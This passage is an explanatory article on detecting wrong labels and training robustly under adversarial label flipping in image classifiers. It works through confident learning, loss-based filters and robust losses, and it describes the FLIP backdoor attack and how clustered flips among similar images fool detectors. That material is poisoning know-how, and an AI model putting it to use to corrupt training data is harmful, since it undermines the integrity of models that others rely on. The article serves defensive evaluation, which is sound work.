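# Label-noise detection and noise-robust training against adversarial label flipping

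## Random label noise and adversarial label flips

Label noise means wrong labels in a classifier's training data. It arises by accident wherever people or programs label examples in bulk. Some methods try to find the wrong labels. Confident learning compares each label with a model's predicted probabilities, and loss-based filters remove or correct examples that a model fits badly. Other methods change the training itself so that wrong labels do less harm. In adversarial label flipping, an attacker chooses which labels to change in order to damage or steer the model. The guarantees and test results for these methods cover accidental noise, so their effectiveness against an attacker depends on how much the attacker's pattern of errors differs from an accidental one.

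In supervised classification, each training example (a photograph, say) is paired with a label ("truck"). The model assigns a probability to every class, and a loss function scores those probabilities against the label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, without checking whether the labels are correct. If a photograph of a truck is labelled "deer", training pushes the model towards answering "deer" for that photograph, and a large network can learn to give that answer with near certainty. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error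 and then failed on new data. Weight decay and dropout, two standard guards against overfitting, did not help.

### Three models of accidental noise

The simplest model is symmetric noise. With K classes and a flip rate δ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels appears with probability δ/(K − 1). In class-conditional noise, errors can depend on the true class. A transition matrix T describes this noise completely. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries label j. The matrix below is an example with invented numbers.

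| True class | Labelled dog | Labelled cat | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cat | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Truck | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each row of the matrix sums to one. Out of 1,000 dog images, about 90 are labeled "cat", and a clear image is as likely to get that label as a blurry or partly hidden one. Symmetric noise at 6% would put 0.94 on the diagonal and 0.03 everywhere else. Researchers also use pair noise, which *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes as sending most of a class's errors to one related class.

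*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes class-conditional noise as still the standard assumption and says that methods built on it have worked even where the noise may vary between examples. (The paper puts the true class in the matrix's columns, which can cause mistakes when comparing its formulas with others.) The paper also assumes that members of a class are more likely to carry that class's label than members of any other class are. This condition is mild, and an attack can satisfy it, as the worked example below shows.

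Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of a label error may depend on the example as well as its class. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) give examples in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*: a dog in a photograph can look like a black cat when lost contrast obscures its fur and snout, and a handwritten 4 can look like a 9 when its open top fills in. They degraded images and tabular records in controlled ways, had a pool of classifiers label the results, and built 90 test settings from them. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two well-known methods for training on noisy labels, failed on some of these settings in ways they did not under comparable levels of noise from fallible raters. The flip rate alone therefore does not determine how hard a noisy dataset is, even without an attacker.

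An attack is formally a special case of instance-dependent noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) defines this noise by the probability, for each example and each wrong class, that the label flips to that class. If every probability is zero or one, the formula can describe any fixed list of flips, but it doesn't describe how they were chosen. Accidental errors are random and tend to average out with enough examples, whereas an attacker chooses flips deliberately and can try many lists to find the most harmful one.

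### What the attacker is after, knows and can change

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on training data by their goal. An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) calls such attacks untargeted, and they are also commonly called indiscriminate. Flipping labels is a crude way to carry one out. NIST notes that it may require poisoning a large percentage of the examples, and that routine monitoring usually detects the drop in accuracy.

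A targeted attack tries to change the model's output on a few chosen inputs, or on one subgroup of inputs, without affecting the rest. NIST regards label flipping as effective for this purpose, but in its account the attacker inserts several examples with the desired wrong label, which the model then learns. An attacker who controls only the labels has to use existing training examples that resemble the target, and there may be few of these if the target is unusual.

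The third goal is a backdoor. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint ripple across the picture, and then predicts the attacker's chosen class. NIST describes backdoor attacks as adding the trigger to both training and test examples, and most do. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that the attacker doesn't need to add it to the training examples. The paper's attack, FLIP, installs a backdoor by changing the labels on unaltered images, so the trigger first appears when the attacker uses it on the finished model. This is difficult for a defender because there is no altered image to find and accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes.

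Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about them, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. NIST counts knowledge of the defence as part of the white-box case, and this may be the most important assumption when judging a defence. An attacker who knows the filter can run it in advance and discard every flip that would look suspicious, so testing the filter only on flips chosen without that knowledge is a weaker test. NIST says the reason to study such well-informed attackers is to test systems against the worst case, and few real attackers will know that much.

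The flip budget is the number of labels the attacker can change, and the flip rate is that number as a share of the training set. A larger budget makes the attack less stealthy. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, more flips typically made the trigger more reliable but lowered accuracy on ordinary images further, while an attack with a smaller budget took less effort.

Ordinary ways of collecting labels can let an attacker control the labels without controlling the data. Crowdsourcing is the clearest example. The data's owner sends images to strangers, who label them for a small fee, and honest workers make enough mistakes that a colluding group could mislabel images without standing out. Jha and colleagues point to ImageNet, where workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labeled more than 14 million images.

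Corrupted labels can also come from a teacher model. In knowledge distillation, a user trains a new "student" model on clean images, using an existing model's predictions as labels. Practitioners had considered this a defence against backdoors, with some reason. When Jha and colleagues distilled a conventionally backdoored teacher, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time on the teacher but only 0.2% of the time on the student. However, a variant of FLIP designed for distillation did backdoor the student. The attacker has more flexibility here because a teacher's label can assign any probabilities to the classes, whereas a crowd worker must choose a single class.

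Users who report content also supply labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups reporting masses of spam as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. This is a less pure case of label flipping than the other two, because spammers also write the messages. Conversely, attackers can submit malicious files to threat-intelligence platforms where antivirus software assigns the labels, so they control the data they submit but not its labels.

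### 1,500 random flips and 1,500 chosen ones

CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs in ten classes, including trucks, deer, dogs and cats. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class. If 1,500 labels (3%) are flipped at random, with every image and every wrong class equally likely, each of the 90 ordered pairs of a true class and a wrong label receives about 17 flips. That number typically varies by about four in either direction. About 150 images in each class lose their correct label, and about 150 images from other classes are wrongly given that class's label.

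Jha and colleagues released a set of 1,500 label flips for the same images, designed to make a model classify any truck with the trigger as a deer. They found the set by searching for labels that make training follow the path of a conventionally backdoored model. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, counted where the flips fall.

| | Random flips (expected) | Published attack set |
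|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 3% | 3% |
| Flips on truck images | 150 | 1,297 |
| Flips to the label "deer" | 150 | 1,209 |
| Trucks relabelled "deer" | about 17 | 1,006 to 1,209 |
| Share of truck images with a wrong label | 3% | 26% |

The range in the fourth row comes from arithmetic. Of the 1,500 flips, at least 1,006 must change a truck's label to "deer", which is at least 60 times the number expected by chance. A ResNet-32 (a small image-recognition network) trained on the attack set classified 99.7% of the trucks with the trigger as "deer". Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% for the same network trained on correct labels.

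In the attack set's transition matrix, nine rows are clean or nearly so, while the truck row has about 0.74 on the diagonal and between 0.20 and 0.24 under "deer". Deer are still far more likely than trucks to be labeled "deer", so the mild condition mentioned earlier holds. A method that estimates such matrices could in principle detect the unusual truck row. But the matrix shows only how many trucks changed label, not which ones, and part of the attack's effect depends on which images are chosen. The attack was weaker when Jha and colleagues used a simpler rule that picked images by how strongly each overlaps with the trigger pattern.

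The flips are also less concentrated than they appear. FLIP's search didn't require them to be in one class, and 203 of the 1,500 are on images other than trucks, while 291 use a label other than "deer". In a second set, which Dey and Islam made with the same procedure to turn dogs into cats, 1,416 flips are on dogs and 1,499 use the label "cat". A defender who searches a single class, or looks for a single wrong label, relies on a pattern that the attack need not produce.

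### Measuring the damage and the detection

Two metrics describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled test examples. Attack success rate, which applies to backdoors, is the share of source-class test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class when they carry the trigger. The baseline for this rate can be above zero because the network confuses some classes even without an attack. When Dey and Islam trained on entirely correct labels, the model still classified 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats, while the rate for trucks and deer was 0.1%. An attack success rate of 6% therefore indicates complete recovery for dogs and cats, but a surviving backdoor for trucks and deer.

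Other measures evaluate a label audit, which gives every training label a suspicion score before the final training. If the defender deletes the most suspicious labels, precision is the share of deleted labels that were bad, and recall is the share of all bad labels that were deleted. Both depend on how many labels the defender deletes, so papers often summarise the whole ranking instead. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn bad label scores higher than a randomly drawn good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Resolving power* (2023) describes AUPRC as the average precision over the range of recall from zero to one. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of bad labels, which is 0.03 here.

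When 3% of labels are bad, the two can differ widely, as in two hypothetical audits of 50,000 labels, 1,500 of them bad. Audit A ranks 1,500 good labels first (perhaps those of odd-looking but correctly labelled images), then all 1,500 bad ones, then the other 47,000 good ones. Every bad label outranks 47,000 of the 48,500 good ones, so the AUROC is 47,000/48,500, or 0.97. Audit B ranks 1,350 of the bad labels first and scatters the other 150 at random among the remaining labels.

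| | AUROC | AUPRC | Bad labels among the top 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit A | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Audit B | 0.95 | 0.91 | about 1,350 |

A has the higher AUROC, but a defender who deletes the 1,500 labels it ranks as most suspicious removes 1,500 good labels and none of the flipped ones. These false alarms barely lower AUROC because they are a small fraction of the 48,500 good labels, yet they fill the whole part of the ranking that the defender acts on. Real audits show milder versions of this problem. On the dog-to-cat flips, Dey and Islam measured an AUROC of 0.959 and an AUPRC of 0.353 for confident learning, compared with 0.951 and 0.727 for an audit that compares each image with the average image of every class.

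Rarity alone doesn't make AUPRC the better measure, although people often say it does. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) calls the usual justification, that AUPRC concentrates on the rare class, unfounded, and says that AUPRC instead gives more weight to the region where few examples are flagged. That region is the one that matters for an audit that will delete a few per cent of the data. *Resolving power* adds that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when samples are small and classes very unequal, which is less of a problem with 1,500 bad labels than with 15.

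Neither summary measures the effect of the missed flips. Missing ten per cent of random errors is a nuisance, but missing ten per cent of flips chosen by an attacker might leave enough for the attack to succeed or might be harmless, and we can't tell which from the ranking. To find out, a tester has to delete what the audit flags, retrain the model, and measure its clean accuracy and attack success, as Dey and Islam do. This requires a full training run for every audit tested.

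## How confident learning and loss-based filters find wrong labels

A label audit has to work without knowing any of the true labels. Confident learning and loss-based filters both train a model on the existing labels, including the wrong ones, and treat a label as suspicious if it agrees poorly with the model's predictions. The methods differ in when they measure agreement and how they decide it is too low.

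### Confident learning on ten examples

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced the method in *Confident Learning* and released it as an open-source package, cleanlab. The method needs the labels and a predicted probability for every class on every example. Each example's probabilities must come from a model that did not train on it and so cannot have memorised its label. Northcutt and colleagues therefore used four-fold cross-validation. They split the data into four parts, trained on three, predicted the fourth, and repeated this until every part had held-out predictions. Any classifier that produces probabilities will work, and they used logistic regression for a set of Amazon reviews.

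The ten examples below have invented probabilities.

| Example | Label | Dog | Cat | Truck | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | cat |
| 5 | cat | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.03 | cat |
| 6 | cat | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 | cat |
| 7 | cat | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | nothing |
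| 8 | cat | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.03 | dog |
| 9 | truck | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | truck |
| 10 | truck | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 | nothing |

Confident learning first sets a threshold for each class. An example's self-confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the example's given label, and the threshold for a class is the mean self-confidence of all examples with that label. The dog threshold is (0.92 + 0.85 + 0.68 + 0.15)/4 = 0.65, the cat threshold is 0.50, and the truck threshold is 0.90.

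An example then counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts towards the most probable of those classes. Example 4 has the label "dog", but its cat probability of 0.80 is above the cat threshold, so it counts as a mislabelled cat. Example 8 counts as a mislabelled dog. Examples 7 and 10 reach no threshold, so they are not counted.

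Example 7 shows why confident learning uses thresholds. A simpler rule that flags every example whose label differs from the most probable class would flag example 7, since the model gives dog a probability of 0.55 and cat only 0.40. Confident learning doesn't flag it, because 0.55 is below the average dog probability that the model gives to examples labeled dog.

The counts form a table that Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint.

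| Label | Counts as dog | Counts as cat | Counts as truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix includes only eight of the ten examples, so calibration scales each row up to sum to the number of examples with that label. The cat row becomes 1.33, 2.67 and 0, and the truck row becomes 0, 0 and 2. Dividing every entry by ten gives an estimate of the joint distribution of given and true labels. By this estimate, 23% of the labels are wrong, and a true dog has a 31% chance (1.33 out of 4.33) of being labeled "cat".

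The last step is to choose which examples to remove. The default rule removes every example off the diagonal of the confident joint, here examples 4 and 8. Other rules take only the number of errors from the calibrated table and choose the examples by ranking. "Prune by class" removes the examples with the lowest self-confidence under each label. "Prune by noise rate" removes, for each pair of classes, the examples whose probability for the suspected class most exceeds the probability of their label. A stricter rule removes an example only if both rankings select it. All of these rules remove examples 4 and 8 here, if 1.33 errors is rounded to one. Final training then gives extra weight to the classes that lost examples. Each of the three remaining dogs gets a weight of 1.44, so together they count as the estimated 4.33 true dogs.

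### When the method is exact

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the default rule can find every wrong label without flagging a correct one, assuming that noise is class-conditional and each label goes wrong independently of the others. The simplest version of the theorem also requires "ideal" probabilities, meaning that every member of a true class gets the same predictions, which equal the class's row in the transition matrix. Finally, each class's own label must be more common among its members than any other label, and more common than it is among the members of any other class.

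A second, more realistic theorem allows the probabilities to be wrong for every example, as long as no error moves a probability across its class threshold and no example reaches two thresholds. MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which the ideal probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, so the model's estimate can be a third too low without changing the count. Neither theorem shows that cross-validation on noisy labels will produce a model this good, and an attacker can target that assumption.

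The published attack that relabels trucks as deer shows how much confident learning depends on ideal probabilities. With them, every truck would get about 0.74 for "truck" and 0.20 to 0.24 for "deer", whatever its label. The truck threshold would be no higher than 0.74 and the deer threshold would be about 0.85, so every truck labelled "deer" would count as a truck and confident learning would find all of them. The theorem therefore holds even for errors this concentrated. But confident learning can miss wrong labels if the model predicts "deer" for the trucks the attacker relabelled, and the attacker can choose trucks for which that is likely.

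### Networks fit correct labels first

Loss-based filters use the training loss itself instead of a held-out model. A large network can eventually fit every label, right or wrong, so these filters work only before it has memorised the wrong ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that deep networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, explain the delay with a photograph of a bird labelled "dog". Training on that photograph pushes the network towards "dog", while training on the correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird" for similar images. For much of training, the correctly labelled birds outweigh the one wrong label, and the loss on the mislabelled photograph stays high. Eventually the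 network memorises that photograph, and its loss falls like any other.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses this window by training two networks side by side, with the same architecture but different random starting parameters. In each small batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. A single network that chose its own training data would keep reinforcing its early mistakes. Han and colleagues expect two networks to make somewhat different mistakes and so correct each other.

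The share of the batch that each network keeps in epoch T (an epoch is one pass through the data) is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the noise rate. With a batch of 128 and 20% noise, each network keeps about 125 examples in the first epoch, 115 in the fifth, and 102 from the tenth onwards. The schedule is loose at first because the networks have not yet memorised anything, and it tightens as memorisation sets in.

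Han and colleagues assume the noise rate is known, and say a validation set can supply an estimate if it isn't. A defender facing an attack does not know the rate. Even with the correct rate, Co-teaching has little room for error when the rate is low. At 3%, it drops about four images per batch, roughly as many as have wrong labels, so each difficult but correctly labelled image it drops leaves a wrongly labelled one in the training data.

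*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) estimates the split from the losses instead of assuming a noise rate. After a short warm-up on all the data, it records the loss of every training example and fits a mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves) to them, one for low losses and one for high. Each example gets a probability w of belonging to the low-loss curve. Suppose the low curve has mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.1 and 80% of the examples, and the high curve has mean 0.7, standard deviation 0.2 and the other 20%. An image with a loss of 0.3 gets w = 0.89, and an image with a loss of 0.4 gets w = 0.21. With the usual cut-off at 0.5, DivideMix discards only the second image's label.

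DivideMix keeps the second image as an unlabelled example and trains on it with the averaged predictions of two networks as its new target. The first image's target is a blend of 89% its given label and 11% the network's prediction. Like Co-teaching, DivideMix uses two networks, and each one trains on the split produced from the other's losses.

The warm-up works as intended under symmetric noise but can fail when labels are flipped only to similar classes. When Li and colleagues flipped 40% of CIFAR-10's labels this way (deer to horse, for instance), the network overfitted to the wrong labels during the warm-up and became overconfident. Most losses ended up near zero, so the mixture could not use them to separate wrong labels from correct ones. Li and colleagues fixed this by penalizing confident predictions during the warm-up. This suggests that a network learns patterned errors sooner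 than scattered ones, which shortens the period in which a loss filter can work.

### Margins averaged over training

A high loss can also mean that an example is hard, such as a dog of an uncommon breed. Pleiss and colleagues try to tell the two apart by using more of the training history. Their measure starts from the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The margin of an example is the logit of its label minus the largest logit among the other classes, and the area under the margin is the average of this difference over the epochs:

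AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ [ z_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of z_i(x) ], with the logits z taken at epoch t.

Suppose that over four epochs the uncommon dog has margins of −1, 0.5, 2 and 3, and the bird labelled "dog" has margins of −3, −4, −2 and 1. In the last epoch the network fits both labels, so a check at that point would miss the error. The dog's average margin is 1.1 and the bird's is −2, so the averages still separate the two examples.

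To find a cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues plant their own errors by assigning randomly chosen examples to an extra, fake class. With 50,000 images and ten real classes, this takes about 4,500 images, which makes the fake class as large as the others. The network can learn the fake label only by memorising it, so the margins of these examples resemble those of real errors. Any real label whose average margin is at or below the 99th percentile of the planted errors' margins is suspect. A second run plants errors in different images so that it can check the ones given fake labels in the first. Both runs stop before the network would start to memorise heavily.

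This is a neat solution for accidental noise, but the planted errors are drawn at random, so the cut-off reflects how low the margins of random errors are. Flips that an attacker chose to fit in with the surrounding data could have higher margins and pass the filter.

### Results on synthetic noise

All these methods do well in their own papers, where the researchers flipped labels at random in clean data. On handwritten digits with half the labels flipped symmetrically, Han and colleagues raised test accuracy from 66% to 91%. With 45% pair noise, they raised it from 57% to 88%. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Li and colleagues report 94.4% accuracy for DivideMix, compared with 57.9% at the end of ordinary training. With 40% noise between similar classes, DivideMix reached 92.1% and ordinary training 72.3%. Detection accounts for only part of this gain, since DivideMix's accuracy fell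 from 92.1% to 86.3% without the blending of labels and predictions. Pleiss and colleagues only deleted suspect examples, and at 40% uniform noise they cut the test error on CIFAR-10 from 43.3% to 12.5%. Training on just the correct labels gave an error of 9.7%.

Northcutt and colleagues also measured how well confident learning detects wrong labels. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, the default rule found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On 50,000 images, that means deleting roughly 4,000 correct labels along with about 8,600 wrong ones, but test accuracy still rose from about 78% to 91%. Confident learning also raises false alarms on real data. When people reviewed 500 of the labels it flagged in ImageNet, they found some kind of problem with 58% of them, including images showing several objects and classes with overlapping definitions.

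One of their experiments is directly relevant to attacks that concentrate flips in a few class pairs. They kept total noise at 40% and raised the share of class pairs with no flips from zero to 60%. Accuracy after confident learning stayed at about 87%, while accuracy with Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, fell from 76% to 60%. Confident learning therefore copes well with errors concentrated between a few classes, at least when the mislabeled images within those classes are chosen at random.

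Confident learning came last overall in an independent comparison of four detectors on images, text, tables and time series (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023). The paper, *AQuA*, also tested margin ranking, CINCER, which can ask a human expert about suspicious labels, and SimiFeat, which needs no trained model and compares each label with those of the most similar examples. It added uniform, asymmetric, class-dependent or instance-dependent noise at rates of up to 40%. SimiFeat came first overall, with CINCER close behind. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, confident learning's weighted F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 45.6, against 73.3 to 76.7 for the others.

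If those scores are weighted over correct and wrong labels, a detector that flags nothing would average 75.8 across noise rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, because most labels are correct. Under uniform noise, margin ranking scored between 75.3 and 76.0 on all eleven tabular and time-series datasets, so it may have flagged very little there. Confident learning seems to have flagged too much and removed a lot of good data. With no added noise, a classifier scored 74.3 on CIFAR-10 before any cleaning and 46.0 after confident learning had cleaned the data, while the other three detectors left it at 73 or above. This is far from what Northcutt and colleagues found. Part of the gap may be because Goswami and colleagues deliberately avoided extensive tuning, and confident learning depends on the quality of the probabilities it gets.

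They also found that cleaning often made no significant difference to the final classifier, because most deep networks tolerated the added noise reasonably well anyway. Accuracy after random flips is therefore a fairly easy test for a detector to pass.

*LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) gives each training label a trust value that falls during training if the network's predictions keep differing from the label. On one set of medical images with 20% symmetric noise, this value separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The best of seven older scores reached 0.91, and margin ranking reached 0.87. This result is for the researchers' own method on a single dataset, and the seven older scores did not include confident learning.

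Neither AQuA's comparison nor LiNC's includes adversarial flips. AQuA offers seven ways of adding noise, three of them for data with several annotators per example, but none of which uses flips chosen to do harm. LiNC's tests use only symmetric noise. The benchmark by Islam and colleagues has no attacker either. Dey and Islam did run confident learning on backdoor flips, which gave the AUROC of 0.959 and AUPRC of 0.353 mentioned earlier.

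### Fifteen wrong labels among twenty similar images

Suppose a dataset contains 20 near-identical photographs of the same truck, perhaps frames from one video, and an attacker relabels 15 of them as "deer". Suppose the photographs also look so different from the other trucks that the model's predictions for them depend mainly on these 20 labels. Unless the model memorises each photograph, it can't tell them apart, so its average loss on them is lowest when its predictions match the label proportions, 75% deer and 25% truck.

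Cross-validation changes these numbers only slightly. If the copies are spread evenly over four folds, three folds each hold four copies labelled "deer" and one labelled "truck", and the fourth holds three and two. A model that predicts one of the first three folds has therefore trained on 11 copies labelled "deer" and 4 labelled "truck", and the model that predicts the fourth has trained on 12 and 3.

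| | 15 wrong labels ("deer") | 5 correct labels ("truck") |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out probability of the label | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Training loss at 75% deer | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Margin at 75% deer | +1.1 | −1.1 |

Every signal makes the correct labels look more suspect than the wrong ones. In confident learning, if the deer threshold is 0.70, the 15 flipped images count as correctly labelled deer and the five unflipped images count as deer mislabelled "truck". If the threshold is 0.85, none of the 20 reaches it and the default rule flags nothing, but any ranking by self-confidence still lists the five correct labels as likelier errors than the 15 wrong ones. SimiFeat has the same weakness without any model, since most of each image's nearest neighbours are labelled "deer".

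The second network in Co-teaching doesn't help, because it trains on the same 20 images and gives the same labels a low loss. Two networks can correct each other's mistakes only if the mistakes differ. DivideMix may make the problem worse, because if the five correct labels fall under the high-loss curve, it replaces them with the networks' own predictions, which lean towards "deer". Deleting those five images would also leave only the attacker's labels in the cluster.

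Cross-validation doesn't fix this because it removes only the effect of an example's own label on its own prediction. That is enough for an isolated error, whose neighbours all have correct labels. Here the other flipped copies stay in the training folds, so the model still learns the wrong label from them. Using more folds makes no real difference. If the defender holds out one image at a time, the training set for a correctly labelled truck has 15 copies labelled "deer" and 4 labelled "truck", which gives a probability of 0.79 for deer. Repeating the procedure with new random folds gives the same result on average.

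Detection depends on the majority label among similar examples and very little on the overall flip rate. In a dataset of 50,000, 15 flips are a flip rate of only 0.03%. If the attacker had flipped five of the 20 images instead of 15, the same calculation would have exposed exactly those five.

Random noise almost never produces such a cluster. At a 3% symmetric flip rate, the chance that at least 11 of 20 given images switch to the same wrong class is below one in 10²⁰. If class-conditional noise relabeled 24% of all trucks as "deer", about the rate in the published attack, it would flip 15 or more of a given 20 trucks about twice in a million tries. The detectors can therefore treat the local majority label as correct when errors are accidental, but their record on random flips is poor evidence of how well they find flips that someone has grouped on purpose.

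A defender could hold out all 20 images together. The predictions would then come from a model trained on the other trucks in the dataset, and the 15 flips would probably stand out. This is practical for near-duplicates, which software can find by comparing images. But the defender has to know which images belong together, and an attacker can also spread the flips over a looser group that no duplicate search would find, such as trucks of one colour photographed against grass.

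## What theorems on noise-robust training guarantee

Noise-robust training keeps every label and changes the loss. For several losses, researchers have proved that random label errors leave the best classifier unchanged. These proofs average over the random errors, so they don't apply when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. A weaker bound holds for every pattern of flips, but it limits only the average damage.

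### Losses that sum to a constant

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss L symmetric if its values over all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model f predicts:

Σᵢ L(f(x), i) = C for every example x and every f.

For mean absolute error, the losses over all K possible labels add up to the same constant whatever the model predicts. If the model gives label y a probability of u_y, the loss is 2 − 2u_y. Half of this is the amount by which u_y falls short of one, and the other half is the probability given to the other classes. Since the probabilities sum to one, the losses over all K labels add up to 2K − 2. With cross-entropy, the sum depends on the prediction.

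| Predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy for each label | Sum | Mean absolute error for each label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.36, 1.61, 2.30 | 4.27 | 0.60, 1.60, 1.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 | 3.30 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 4.00 |

The risk R(f) is the average loss of f under correct labels. Under symmetric noise at rate η, the expected loss on an example of true class y is

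(1 − η) L(f(x), y) + η/(K − 1) · Σ L(f(x), i), summed over the wrong labels i.

For a symmetric loss, the sum over the wrong labels is C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this and averaging over all examples gives the risk under noise:

R_η(f) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R(f) + ηC/(K − 1).

With ten classes, mean absolute error and 3% noise, this is 0.967 R(f) + 0.06. Every classifier's risk shrinks by the same factor and shifts by the same amount, so the classifier with the lowest risk stays the same. This holds as long as the factor is positive, so η must be below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. At 90%, every label is equally likely for every image, so the labels carry no information.

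Ghosh and colleagues observed this effect in experiments. When they trained networks on handwritten digits with 60% symmetric noise, test accuracy was still 98.0% with mean absolute error but fell to 58.9% with cross-entropy. Without noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.1% with both losses. At 60% noise, it fell to 53.3% with mean absolute error and 30.8% with cross-entropy.

The theorem that the best classifier is unchanged concerns the expected loss, but a training set is a finite sample in which each image has one label. This is why mean absolute error could still lose 25 points. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the error of the classifier with the lowest training loss approaches the noise-free optimum, provided that the training set is large compared with the model's capacity. A network that can memorise its whole training set doesn't meet that condition, because it can bring mean absolute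 error to zero by fitting every wrong label. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* shows a similar effect with two well-known robust losses on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. Accuracy rises quickly, then stalls or declines as the network starts to overfit the wrong labels.

Mean absolute error is also hard to train with. The size of its gradient with respect to the label's logit is 2u_y(1 − u_y), where u_y is the probability the model gives the label, compared with 1 − u_y for cross-entropy. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so the two gradients are about 0.02 and 0.99. A loss that has small gradients when the model gives the label a low probability therefore has small gradients on most examples at the start of training. In an extreme case reported in *No Unique Minimizer, No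 Problem* (Majumdar, Deo and colleagues, 2026), training with mean absolute error on correctly labeled skin images produced a model that gave every image the most common label, for an accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 73.2% for cross-entropy.

### Where the proof relies on chance

The derivation replaces an example's label with an average over all the labels it might have received. This average introduces a sum over all K classes, which symmetry turns into a constant. An attacker assigns each image one definite label, so there is no such sum for symmetry to simplify.

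Suppose a model gives the same output for every image in a group. If wᵢ is the share of those images with label i, and uᵢ is the probability the model assigns to that label, then the average mean absolute error on the group is 2 − 2 Σ wᵢuᵢ. This is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common label, so minimizing mean absolute error amounts to taking a majority vote within the group.

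Mean absolute error, the robust loss, helps when a minority of the labels in a group are wrong but hurts when a majority are. In the earlier example, 15 of 20 near-identical trucks were relabelled "deer". Predicting "deer" with certainty gives an average loss of 0.5, and predicting "truck" with certainty gives 1.5. Cross-entropy would give "deer" a probability of 75%, so the robust loss makes the model more certain of the attacker's answer. If the attacker had flipped only five of the 20 labels, a model trained with cross-entropy would give "deer" 25%, while one trained with mean absolute error would still predict "truck" with certainty.

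Ghosh and colleagues also prove two theorems for less uniform noise. One lets the error rate η_x differ from example to example but requires all wrong labels to be equally likely. The classifier that minimizes risk on clean labels then also minimizes it on noisy labels, provided every η_x is below (K − 1)/K and the minimum clean risk is zero. If the minimum clean risk is r > 0, the clean risk after noisy training is at most r/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)), where η_max is the highest error rate of any example. For ten classes, r = 0.05 and η_max = 50%, the bound is about 0.11. An attacker who changes a chosen label with certainty sets η_x to one for that image, which is above the theorem's limit.

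The other theorem covers class-conditional noise. It also requires zero clean risk, and each class's own label must be more common among its members than any wrong label. The published attack on trucks meets the label requirement, since about 74% of trucks keep the label "truck" and the other 26% are labeled "deer" or another wrong class. If the attacker had relabeled trucks at random, mean absolute error would in theory be immune to an attack of this size. The attacker avoids the theorem's guarantee by choosing which images within the class to relabel, and doesn't need a higher flip rate.

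### Newer losses and the noise they assume

Much later work looks for a compromise between mean absolute error, which tolerates noise, and cross-entropy, which trains quickly. Generalized cross-entropy, from *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018), is the standard example:

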